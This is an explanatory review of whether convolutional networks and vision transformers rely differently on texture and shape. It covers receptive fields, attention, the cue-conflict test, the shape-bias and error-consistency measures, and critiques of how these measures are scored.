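# Whether convolutional networks and vision transformers rely on different visual cues

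## What are convolutional networks and vision transformers, and what is a visual cue?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. The constants in these operations, called weights, are learned from labelled examples. Two designs dominate. A convolutional network (CNN) applies small learned filters across the image in successive layers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them through an operation called attention. CNNs were the standard choice through the 2010s, and ViTs were introduced in 2020.

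A visual cue is a kind of visual information that can be used to identify an object, such as texture, shape or colour. Texture is the fine pattern that repeats over a surface, such as fur or brickwork. Shape is the arrangement of contours, either of the whole object (global shape) or of its parts (local shape). People often say that CNNs rely on texture and ViTs on shape. *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) treats the claim about CNNs as established.

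Most of the evidence on this question comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. It has 1.3 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014, *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*). Accuracy on ImageNet usually means the share of images for which the model assigns the highest probability to the correct class.

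### Filters, pooling and the receptive field

A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small grids of weights, commonly 3×3. The layer places a filter on one spot of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and writes the sum of the products at the same spot in an output grid. Then it moves the filter by one pixel and repeats. The output grid, called a feature map, has high values wherever the image matches the filter's pattern, such as a vertical edge. A layer has many filters, each producing its own map, and the next layer applies its filters to all of these maps together. Between layers, a simple nonlinear function is applied, often one that replaces negative values with zero, because without it the stacked layers would be equivalent to a single linear operation.

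Pooling shrinks the maps. In Simonyan and Zisserman's networks, known as VGG, a 2×2 window moves across each map two pixels at a time and keeps only the largest value at each position, which halves the map's height and width. Five rounds of pooling reduce a map from 224×224 to 7×7.

The receptive field of a unit (one value in a feature map) is the part of the image that can affect it. A unit in the first layer of 3×3 filters has a receptive field of 3×3 pixels. A unit in the second layer combines a 3×3 block of first-layer units, whose fields overlap, so it depends on 5×5 pixels, and a unit in the third layer depends on 7×7. Simonyan and Zisserman preferred three such layers to a single layer of 7×7 filters because they need fewer weights (27C² against 49C², where C is the number of input maps and of output maps) and apply the nonlinear function three times instead of once.

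Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a general formula for a network with a single path from input to output:

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

Here $r_0$ is the width of the receptive field in pixels, $k_l$ is the filter width in layer $l$, and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Three 3×3 layers of stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. Pooling has a large effect because the strides are multiplied together. After one pooling step of stride 2, each further 3×3 layer adds 4 pixels instead of 2, and after five such steps it adds 64. The documentation of the *receptive field* software library, which accompanies the article, lists 483 pixels for ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN and the usual baseline, and 1,027 for the deeper ResNet-101. Both are wider than the standard input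 image, which is 224 pixels wide.

These figures are upper bounds, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the unit more than pixels at the margin. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence as the partial derivative of the unit's value with respect to that pixel. Central pixels have more influence because they reach the unit along many more paths through the layers. In the simplest case, one-dimensional filters of width 2 with all weights equal to one, the influence is just the number of paths, so four layers give 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. With more layers this curve approaches a Gaussian. The effective receptive field, meaning the region whose pixels have appreciable influence, therefore grows with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows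 in proportion to that number. The proof covers idealised networks. In real ones, Luo and colleagues found that the effective field starts small and grows during training.

### Patches and attention

The transformer began as a design for machine translation. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Their model cuts an image of height $H$ and width $W$ into square patches of side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. A 224×224 image cut into 16×16 patches gives 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and one learned linear map turns them into a token, the list of numbers that represents the patch. The model adds a learned position embedding to each token to mark where the patch came from. It also puts a class token, which belongs to no patch, at the front of the sequence, and the final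 classifier takes only this token as input.

The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the Base size. Each layer first mixes the tokens by attention and then runs a small network on every token separately. The attention step follows a formula from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

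Three learned matrices turn each token into a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. Stacking these lists for the whole sequence gives $Q$, $K$ and $V$. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with every token's key to get one score per token. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, because long keys would otherwise produce very large scores and stall the learning. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The token's output is the weighted average of all the values. A layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

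Self-attention differs from convolution in two ways. First, one attention layer connects every position to every other, while Vaswani and colleagues point out that ordinary convolutions need a stack of layers to do the same. Second, the attention weights between two patches in a ViT depend on what those patches contain, whereas a trained convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image.

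### Built-in assumptions and training

An inductive bias is an assumption built into a model's design before it learns from data. Convolution has two important ones. Locality is the assumption that nearby pixels are related. Translation equivariance means that a pattern is processed the same way wherever it occurs, so shifting the image shifts the feature map with it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that a ViT has much less of this kind of inductive bias. The network that processes each token separately is local and equivariant, but attention is global, and at the start of training the position embeddings carry no information about which patches are neighbours.

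ViTs need a lot of training data. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation, the first ViTs scored a few percentage points lower than ResNets of similar size. They scored higher than ResNets after pretraining on larger datasets, namely ImageNet-21k, with 14 million images, and Google's in-house JFT, with 303 million. In pretraining, a model first learns from another, usually larger dataset before a shorter round of training on the target task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also compared models pretrained on subsets of JFT. A ViT that needed about as much computation as ResNet-50 did much worse than ResNet-50 with 9 million images, but better with 90 million or more.

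A published ViT and a published CNN may well differ in their training data, and they often differ in training recipe too, meaning the augmentation, regularisation, schedule and objective. Augmentation is training on altered copies of the images. Simonyan and Zisserman used random crops, mirror images and colour shifts. Recipes for transformers add stronger alterations, such as Mixup, which blends two images, CutMix, which pastes a rectangle of one image into another, and Random Erasing, which overwrites a rectangle. Regularisation is a wider term for measures that discourage a model from memorising its training set.

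In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 with a training recipe close to the one for transformers, including 300 passes through the data instead of 90. Its ImageNet accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.8% without any change to the layers. Accuracy doesn't measure which cues a network uses, but a recipe that changes accuracy could plausibly change the cues too.

Distillation, which trains one model (the student) to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher), further complicates the comparison. Some popular transformers had a CNN as their teacher, so Jiang, Khorram and Li put them in a separate group in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022). They also separate older CNNs, which were trained with less augmentation, from newer versions of the same ResNet-50.

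### Models between the two families

Networks rescale their internal values between layers to keep training stable. CNNs usually use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map by the mean and variance of its values across a whole batch of training images. Transformers usually use layer normalisation, which rescales the values at each token by their own mean and variance, without reference to any other image. Normalisation is one of several design choices that usually differ between CNNs and transformers but are not part of convolution or attention itself. Two hybrid designs separate these choices from the type of network they usually accompany.

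*Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced Swin, a transformer that restores locality. Swin starts from patches of only 4×4 pixels, 3,136 of them for a 224×224 image. Attention among all of these would need nearly 10 million weights per head, so Swin computes attention only inside windows of 7×7 patches, which reduces the number to about 154,000. The next layer shifts the windows by about half their width, so that patches on either side of an old border share a window. Between stages, Swin merges each 2×2 group of neighbouring patches into one token, so the resolution falls in steps, as it does in a CNN.

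ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows from transformers. In *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, Liu and colleagues started with the ResNet-50 trained with the improved recipe and changed it step by step to resemble Swin, without adding attention. They replaced the first layer with one that divides the image into 4×4 patches, and switched to filters that each process a single feature map and so, like attention, mix information only across positions. They also enlarged the filters from 3×3 to 7×7, used fewer nonlinear functions and replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation. Few of the changes raised accuracy much on their own (the change of normalisation took it from 81.4% to 81.5%), but the finished network reached 82.0%, against 81.3% for the Swin model of the same size. A variant that keeps the same resolution throughout, as a plain ViT does, also came within 0.2 percentage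 points of the ViT at each of three sizes.

| Model | First step | How positions mix | Normalisation | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | overlapping 7×7 filters, then pooling | 3×3 filters | batch | falls in stages |
| ConvNeXt | separate 4×4 patches | 7×7 filters | layer | falls in stages |
| Swin | separate 4×4 patches | attention in 7×7-patch windows | layer | falls in stages |
| ViT | separate patches, often 16×16 | attention among all tokens | layer | constant |

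ConvNeXt and Swin differ in little except the mixing step, so comparing them shows the effect of attention more clearly than the usual comparison of ResNet-50 with a ViT, which differ in almost every way.

### Why locality suggests texture, and why it does not settle the matter

One reason to expect CNNs to favour texture is that they can detect it in their first few layers. A window of 7×7 pixels is enough to pick up a bit of fur but far too small for the outline of a cat. To detect global shape, a CNN has to relate contours that lie far apart, which only deep layers can do. If the fur alone predicts the label, training does little to make the network learn anything more. A ViT, by contrast, can compare distant patches from the first layer on.

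But the receptive fields of late units in ResNet-50 are more than twice as wide as the image. The effective field is smaller, but the design still allows the network to detect the layout of a whole object. Ghiasi and colleagues generated images that strongly activate particular units of a ViT. They found that early layers respond to edges and textures, and later layers to parts and then whole objects, as earlier work had found in CNNs.

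The ViT also does more local processing than its reputation suggests. It first processes each patch separately, and Liu and colleagues observe that cutting an image into patches and mapping each one linearly is a convolution with a large filter that moves by its own full width. Any texture that fits into 16×16 pixels is present in a token before attention is applied. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in the lowest layers draw on most of the image, while others draw on the area close to the patch being processed, much as an early convolutional layer would.

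An experiment by Ghiasi and colleagues also supports this. They isolated the class token from the patches until the last layer of a 12-layer ViT, and the model still classified 78.6% of the validation images correctly, compared with 84.2% when intact. They conclude that the model gathers its global summary mostly at the end, much as a CNN does with a final pooling step. The result shows that a model can access the whole image in every layer without summarizing it in every layer. It doesn't show that the earlier layers work locally, because the patches could still exchange information with each other throughout.

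The argument has another gap, because a model could use long-range attention to compare contours or just as well to collect evidence of the same fur from all over the picture. Architecture determines which cues are easy to extract, but experiments are needed to show which of them a trained model relies on.

### Cues and regions

A cue is a kind of information, while a region is a place in the image. One region can carry several cues, so it is easy to draw a wrong conclusion about cues from a finding about regions.

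A saliency map scores each part of an image by its contribution to a classifier's prediction. If the map for a photograph labelled "cat" highlights the left ear, it does not show whether the classifier relied on the ear's pointed outline, its fur or its colour, because all three occupy the same pixels. A second classifier could therefore produce an identical map while relying on a different cue. Two classifiers that both rely on fur could also produce different maps, if one uses the fur on the ear and the other uses the fur on the flank.

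Hiding parts of the picture also fails to separate outline from texture. Jiang and colleagues divide an image into a 7×7 grid, keep some of the squares, blur the rest and record how confident the model remains. This shows that certain squares are enough for the prediction, which is firmer evidence than a coloured map, but a square containing the ear includes both its outline and its fur. To separate the two, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other, for instance by giving the ear the texture of elephant skin without changing its outline.

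Researchers have used three kinds of test on CNNs and ViTs. A cue-conflict test combines the shape of one class with the texture of another and records which of the two classes the model predicts. Cue suppression weakens a single cue in an ordinary image and measures how much accuracy drops. Saliency comparisons compare saliency maps from different models. These maps provide evidence about which image regions matter, but linking those regions to particular cues requires further argument.

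## When shape and texture disagree, which does each family follow?

The common view that CNNs rely on texture comes largely from one cue-conflict experiment. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and four CNNs pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. People tended to answer "cat", while the networks tended to answer "elephant". In *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021) found that ViTs chose the shape more often than a ResNet did on the same pictures. The popular contrast between the two families comes from these results and a few similar ones.

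Geirhos and colleagues also tested CNNs on black silhouettes and line drawings, which have little or no texture. The CNNs did much worse than people, which suggests that they rely on texture. But these networks had been trained only on photographs, and CNNs do poorly on any image that looks very different from their training data. A picture with both shape and texture looks more like a photograph, so a wrong answer is easier to interpret.

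### Building the images

The shapes came from 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and clock. The textures came from 48 images, three per category. Animal textures are usually patches of skin or fur that fill the frame. A bottle has no surface pattern of its own, so the researchers used pictures of many bottles side by side. This fits their definition of texture as an area whose statistics stay the same from place to place, although each bottle still has a shape. They define shape as all the contours that describe an object's form, including those inside the silhouette, so the test doesn't separate global shape from local shape.

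The test used only source images that all four CNNs classified correctly. So if a network doesn't classify an image with a cat's shape and another object's texture as a cat, it can't be because the network failed to recognise the cat in the original photograph.

To merge two sources they used style transfer, a method that Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published in 2016. A trained CNN first processes both images. From the object photograph, the method keeps the feature maps of a deep layer, which record what is where. From the texture image, it keeps a table called a Gram matrix for each of several layers:

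$$G_{ij} = \sum_{p} F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

Here $F_i(p)$ is the value of feature map $i$ at position $p$. Because the sum runs over all positions, the table records which filters tend to respond together but not where. The method then adjusts the pixels of a new image, step by step, until its feature maps resemble those of the object and its Gram matrices resemble those of the texture. The separation is imperfect, and Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) object in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the texture component of these images still carries colour and pieces of contour.

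The sources allow 160 × 48 = 7,680 pairs, but Geirhos and colleagues made only 1,280 images so that one person could see them all in a session. They made five for each of the 256 combinations of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis excludes the 80 images in which the two categories match (such as a bicycle with a bicycle texture), so 1,200 images with conflicting categories remain.

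### The shape-bias score

An answer can name the shape class, the texture class or neither. If $n_s$ is the number of shape answers and $n_t$ the number of texture answers, then

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Suppose a network chooses the shape class for 240 of the 1,200 images, the texture class for 560 and something else for 400. Its shape bias is 240 / (240 + 560) = 30%. This calculation excludes the last 400 images. Across all 1,200, the network chose the shape class only 20% of the time.

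Now suppose a second network also names the shape class on 240 images, but names the texture class on only 160 and misses both on 800. Its shape bias is 60%, twice the first network's, though it recognised no more shapes. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, criticise the score because it rises when a model gets worse at texture as well as when it gets better at shape. A program picking one of the 16 categories at random would score about 50%, since it would name the two classes equally often.

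### People and the first CNNs

In the main experiment, ten people each sat in a dark cabin with their head on a chin rest and went through all 1,280 images in 47 minutes. Each trial showed a small fixation square for 300 milliseconds, the image for 200, and a noise pattern for another 200. (The main text gives 300 for the image, but the timetable in the appendix only adds up with 200.) The noise limits feedback in the human visual system, which makes the comparison fairer to networks that process an image in a single pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions favoured neither shape nor texture. Participants were told to choose the object they saw and that no answer was right or wrong.

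The networks choose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the researchers mapped those classes onto the 16 categories, with "tabby cat" counting as "cat". People had a shape bias of 95.9%. AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, had 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Three other CNNs (one very deep, one very wide and one very compact) and a ResNet-101 trained on a different set of photographs also followed texture more often than shape.

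The human figure is also a ratio. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) reports that the ten participants each named the shape class between 62% and 86% of the time, with an average of about 78%. They seldom named the texture class, but they often recognised neither object because many of the images are hard to read.

Two control experiments tested whether the wording of the task had produced the human preference for shape. When the researchers told ten new participants to ignore the textures, the answers hardly changed. When they told another ten to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, these participants still showed a substantial shape bias.

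In another control, Geirhos and colleagues replaced the style-transfer images with pieces of texture cut to the silhouette of an object. People again followed the shape, while the CNNs favoured texture less strongly than before. The researchers find these images harder to interpret, but the result is a reason not to treat 22% as a fixed property of ResNet-50. Convolution also does not force a network to prefer texture, since the same architecture reached 81% after training on images with scrambled textures.

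### Do networks and people fail on the same images?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on entirely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann therefore introduced error consistency, which measures whether two observers get the same images right and the same images wrong. It discounts the agreement that would arise by chance. If the observers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected share of images on which both are right or both are wrong is

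$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency compares the observed share, $c_{obs}$, with this expectation, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Suppose a person classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and a network classifies 60 correctly. By chance, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.4 = 8%, for 56% agreement. If they are actually both right on 59 images and both wrong on 19, for 78% agreement, then κ = (0.78 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative κ means they agree less often.

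On the cue-conflict images, an answer counts as correct only if it names the shape class. Scored this way, pairs of people had an average consistency (κ) of .331. Consistency with people was .068 for ResNet-50 and .080 for AlexNet. CNNs were far more consistent with each other. For example, ResNet-50 had a κ of .711 with CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system. Among 16 CNNs, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were not more consistent with people on these images.

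Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann conclude that people and CNNs very probably use different strategies. They may well be right, but the contrast between .068 and .331 exaggerates the case. By the paper's formula, two observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ can agree on at most a fraction $1 - |p_1 - p_2|$ of the images. ResNet-50 named the shape class on 18% of the images and the average person on about 78%, so they could agree on at most 40%, while chance alone gives 32%. With those accuracies, κ can't exceed about .12. Much of the low score therefore comes from ResNet-50 following the shape far less often than people do.

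The same caution applies to a further result in the paper. Among four networks, some of which had trained partly or wholly on stylised images, consistency with people rose along with shape bias:

| Shape bias of the network | κ with people |
|---|---|
| 20.5% | .066 |
| 21.4% | .068 |
| 34.7% | .098 |
| 81.4% | .195 |

A network that names the shape more often comes closer to human accuracy on this test, which raises the highest κ it can reach, so some of the increase in κ is automatic. Even the last network, whose shape bias is not far below the human figure, agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, so following the shape isn't enough to reproduce human errors.

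### Vision transformers on the same images

Tuli and colleagues tested four ViTs and one CNN. The ViTs were Base and Large models, each tested with 16-pixel and 32-pixel patches. The CNN was BiT-M-R50x1, a ResNet-50 variant from a Google project on large-scale pretraining. All five were trained on both ImageNet-21k and the standard ImageNet, so the outcome can't be explained by a difference in training images, a common flaw in such comparisons.

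The ViTs had a higher shape bias than the ResNet. Tuli and colleagues plot the scores without printing percentages, so the size of the gap is harder to cite than its direction. The design also limits what can be concluded about architecture, because a single ResNet represents all CNNs, every ViT has several times as many weights as the ResNet, and each family used its own training recipe.

The ViTs also had a higher κ with people than the ResNet did. Because κ registers only whether an answer is right, Tuli and colleagues added two measures of what kind of mistakes an observer makes. The first looks at how the errors spread over the 16 true categories. The second looks at how they spread over all 240 ways of mistaking one category for another. In both cases they convert the error counts of two observers into proportions $p$ and $q$ and compute the Jensen–Shannon distance:

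$$JS(p,q) = \sqrt{\frac{D(p\,\|\,m) + D(q\,\|\,m)}{2}}, \qquad D(p\,\|\,m) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i}$$

where $m$ is the average of $p$ and $q$. The distance is zero when the two observers distribute their errors identically. Imagine a person and a network who both fail mainly on cars, but the person calls them trucks and the network calls them ovens. The first measure treats the two as alike, and the second treats them as far apart.

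The ViTs were again closer to people on the first measure, but the ResNet was closer on the second, which surprised Tuli and colleagues. They point out that shape bias ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, which make up most of the mistakes in the full table of errors. The paper therefore supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. ViTs were more like people in which images they got wrong, but less like people in what they mistook the objects for.

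Tuli and colleagues then trained the ResNet and the smallest ViT further on altered copies of ImageNet images. The alterations were rotation, blanked-out rectangles, blur, colour distortion, added noise and a filter that brings out edges. Shape bias rose in both models, and ImageNet accuracy fell slightly, more so in the ResNet.

The networks' agreement with people (κ) did not rise with their shape bias. It fell significantly for the ResNet and did not change significantly for the ViT. In the 2020 experiment with stylised training, by contrast, shape bias and κ had risen together. The two can diverge because shape bias can rise when a network gives fewer texture answers, even if it doesn't recognise more shapes. Checking whether that happened in the ResNet would require the raw counts.

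Small differences in κ need careful interpretation. Researchers later used κ to rank many models, including ViTs, as in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021). *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) calculates confidence intervals for such values and finds that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too unstable to separate one model from another. This limitation applies to the ranking of ViTs above a ResNet.

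### Later comparisons of the two families

Other groups also found a higher shape bias in ViTs than in CNNs. Naseer and colleagues reported in 2021 that DeiT-S, a small ViT, relied less on texture than ResNet-50. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared ViTs with a CNN closer to them in design, ConvNeXt, which adopts most features of a transformer except attention. The ViTs still had the higher shape bias. Their lead was much smaller among models trained with CLIP, a method that teaches models to match images with captions. Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, likewise found a marked shape bias in CLIP models built on CNNs.

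The highest score for any ViT in the 2023 comparison was 46.4%, so even that model chose the texture more often than the shape. The same article cites a score of 87% for a ViT with 22 billion weights, but that model is far larger than the ones people usually have in mind when they say that transformers rely on shape.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent measurements in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They ran the original 1,280 images through 20 networks trained only on standard ImageNet, and computed shape bias from each network's first choice among all 1,000 classes. The table shows a selection of their results. CMT is a hybrid that extracts local features by convolution and combines them by global attention.

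| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CNN | 73% | 10% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 76% | 19% |
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 77% | 27% |
| ResNet-152 | CNN | 78% | 26% |
| Inception V3 | CNN | 77% | 56% |
| ViT-S | transformer | 79% | 27% |
| ViT-B | transformer | 79% | 34% |
| Swin-S | transformer with local windows | 83% | 21% |
| Swin-B | transformer with local windows | 83% | 24% |
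| CMT-S | hybrid | 83% | 32% |
| CMT-B | hybrid | 85% | 33% |

The two families overlap in how often they follow shape over texture. Most comparisons pair ViT-B with ResNet-50, and ViT-B follows shape much more often. But ViT-S only matches ResNet-101, and both Swin models score lower than those two. The model with the highest shape score is a CNN, Inception V3. All the transformers and hybrids gave about two or more texture answers for every shape answer.

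Kim and colleagues decline to compare the two families because the CNNs had trained only with random crops, while the transformers had also trained on mixed images. Their reservation is fair, but the mixing may not have helped the transformers on this test. When they restricted the answers to the test's categories, eight ResNet-50s trained with recipes similar to the transformers' scored between 19% and 22%, compared with 22% for the plain ResNet-50.

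Inception V3 is also an example of how little can be learned from a high score alone. In the 2020 data, it named the shape class on 27% of the images and ResNet-152 did so on 21%. That difference is too small to explain why Inception V3's shape bias was twice as high, so it probably leads mostly because it gave fewer texture answers.

Scores for the same architecture can also vary a lot. When Kim and colleagues restricted answers to the test's categories, they reproduced the 2018 figure for ResNet-50 almost exactly (22.2% against 22.1%), but they got 26.4% for AlexNet instead of 42.9%, most likely because the trained copies of the network were different. This difference of 16.5 percentage points is about as large as the gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-B.

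Among the CNNs, shape bias tends to rise with the width of the receptive field. BagNets, which are ResNet-50s with fields of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels, score 5% or less. The VGG networks, with fields of 150 to 268 pixels, score 8% to 14%, and the ResNets, which have even wider fields, score 19% to 27%. This fits the expectation that a network needs a wide field to compare distant contours. AlexNet is an exception, scoring 20% with a field of only 167 pixels. Within the VGG and ResNet families, networks with wider fields also usually have more layers and higher accuracy, so we can't tell from the trend which of the three raises shape bias.

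## Is the conflict test a fair measure?

Researchers have criticised both the images in the cue-conflict test and its scoring method. A flaw that shifts every network's score by about the same amount would not change how CNNs and ViTs rank, so the criticisms matter most for this comparison where a flaw could affect one family more than the other.

### Colour and contours in the texture cue

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert and colleagues dispute the 2018 result. Their first objection is that the texture cue also carries colour and contours. One of their examples combines a boat's shape with a chair's texture. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised pieces of chair outlines, but the test counts this as a texture answer.

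Kim and colleagues used correlations to test whether style transfer separates shape from texture cleanly. For each category, they compared how well networks recognised each cue in the cue-conflict images with how well they recognised plain silhouettes and edge drawings. If the separation were clean, accuracy on the shape cue should correlate with accuracy on both silhouettes and edge drawings, and accuracy on the texture cue with neither. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on the edge drawings but not the silhouettes, and accuracy on the texture cue also correlated somewhat with accuracy on the edge drawings. With only sixteen categories, these correlations are rough, but they suggest that the shape cue in these images conveys mostly local contours and that the texture cue conveys some shape too.

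### Texture in the background

Burgert and colleagues also object that style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. Because a CNN adds up local evidence from all positions, the extra area could push it towards the texture class even if it has no preference for texture as such.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, had already measured how much the background matters. They faded the background of each of the 1,200 conflicting images in equal steps, from the original to plain white, leaving the textured object unchanged.

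They also replaced the classification task with one from research on children. From about age two, children tend to extend a new word to objects of the same shape. Each trial uses an anchor image, a second image with the same shape but a different texture, and a third with the same texture but a different shape. The network turns each image into a list of numbers in its second-to-last layer. The trial counts as a shape decision if the anchor's list is more similar to the shape match's list than to the texture match's, and as a texture decision otherwise. Every trial produces a decision, so none drop out of the score, and a network with no preference would score 50%.

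With the full background, an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 made shape decisions in only 2% of trials. With a white background, it chose the shape slightly more often than the texture. The ViTs also strongly preferred texture with the full background, but 70% to 80% of their decisions were for shape with the white one. The background has a large effect, but the ViTs chose shape more often than the ordinary ResNet-50 once it was removed. The highest score, nearly 100%, came from a CNN, a ResNet-50 trained without labels using a method called DINO.

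Untrained ResNet-50s with random weights also made mostly shape decisions. In this experiment the anchor and its shape match had the same outline in the same place, so pixel overlap could explain the choice. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with objects of varied sizes in random positions. All the networks still chose the shape match more often than chance.

A third experiment combined 16 simple new shapes with 16 textures, so that no image belonged to a familiar category. Shape decisions became less frequent, and some networks made more texture decisions than shape decisions when the objects were large. Untrained ResNet-50s now scored close to 50% when the positions varied, while the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and ViT scored higher than their untrained versions. Training on ImageNet had therefore made both networks more sensitive to shape, even though ResNet-50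 is the standard example of a texture-biased CNN.

CNNs can favour texture over shape even when the background is blank, as they did when Geirhos and colleagues filled silhouettes with pieces of texture. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that this kind of filling can erase the contours inside the object and add recognisable parts of another object.

Doshi and colleagues later tested 86 networks on images with the background texture removed, and shape bias rose consistently. They conclude instead that the networks can't have become better at representing shape, because neither the networks nor the shapes had changed.

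### Silhouette icons

Burgert and colleagues' third objection is that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have encouraged them to match outlines when they were unsure. Tartaglini and colleagues had raised the same possibility. Many participants may have recognised both the cat and the elephant skin, and the icons would then favour "cat".

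The control experiments with different instructions don't rule this out if the participants saw the same icons. Burgert and colleagues used written category names and a button for unclear images, but they didn't show cue-conflict images. So none of these studies measured how people would classify the original images without the icons. The objection weakens the claim that the gap between people and networks is as large as 96% versus 22%. It doesn't affect the comparison between CNNs and ViTs, because networks don't see the icons.

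### Cues that are hard to recognise

To measure how readable the cue-conflict images are, Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape class and the texture class. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42% of the time.

They also disagreed with each other about the textures. Fleiss' kappa, which is related to the κ used for error consistency but works for any number of people, was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, where 1 means complete agreement. One cause is the choice of categories, which come from earlier research on degraded images. Many are large, rigid objects such as cars and boats, whose plain metal surfaces do little to identify them.

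Part of the human preference for shape may therefore come from textures that people couldn't identify. Unidentifiable textures can't explain the CNN results, because the CNNs classified the images by texture. If anything, the human data suggest that the CNNs relied on the less recognisable cue, although networks may easily recognise patterns that people find unclear.

The balance between shape and texture also varies from image to image, and style transfer offers no direct way to set it. Kim and colleagues show an example in which an elephant texture almost completely hides the shape of a keyboard. A network could give the texture answer on such an image without preferring texture.

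### What the ratio hides

Kim and colleagues also object that shape bias doesn't measure how often a network recognises either cue. In their example, a network that names the shape on 8% of the images and the texture on 2% has a shape bias of 80%. A network that names them on 80% and 20% has the same shape bias, even though it recognises a cue ten times as often.

Their other objection is that the usual scoring ignores every ImageNet class outside the test's 16 categories. Suppose a network's first three choices are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and only the last two are among the 16. The scoring records "cat", even though the network ranked "rabbit" first.

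Kim and colleagues report averages over their CNNs for both ways of scoring:

| Permitted answers | Shape class | Texture class | Ratio of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 1,000 classes | 4% | 21% | 4 / (4 + 21) = 16% |
| restricted list | 20% | 30% | 20 / (20 + 30) = 40% |

The restriction changed the scores of individual networks much less than it changed the ratios in the last column. ResNet-50 went from 19% to 22%, Inception V3 from 56% to 50%, and the mean of all 14 CNNs from 17% to 19%. The last column seems to show a strong preference for texture becoming a mild one, but it contains ratios of averages, which can differ from the average of the networks' own ratios.

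The 40% can't be reconciled with the individual scores. A ratio of averages is a weighted mean of the individual ratios, with each network weighted by its number of shape and texture answers. With the restricted list, Inception V3 was the only CNN to score above 30%. The 14 networks named one of the two classes on 50% of the images on average, so even if Inception V3 had done so on every image, it would have supplied only a seventh of these answers. The ratio of the averages therefore couldn't exceed about 32%.

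The averages for the restricted list must therefore use a different scoring method. The individual scores are the better guide because they reproduce the 2018 figure for ResNet-50. They suggest that the choice of labels has little effect on most networks' shape bias.

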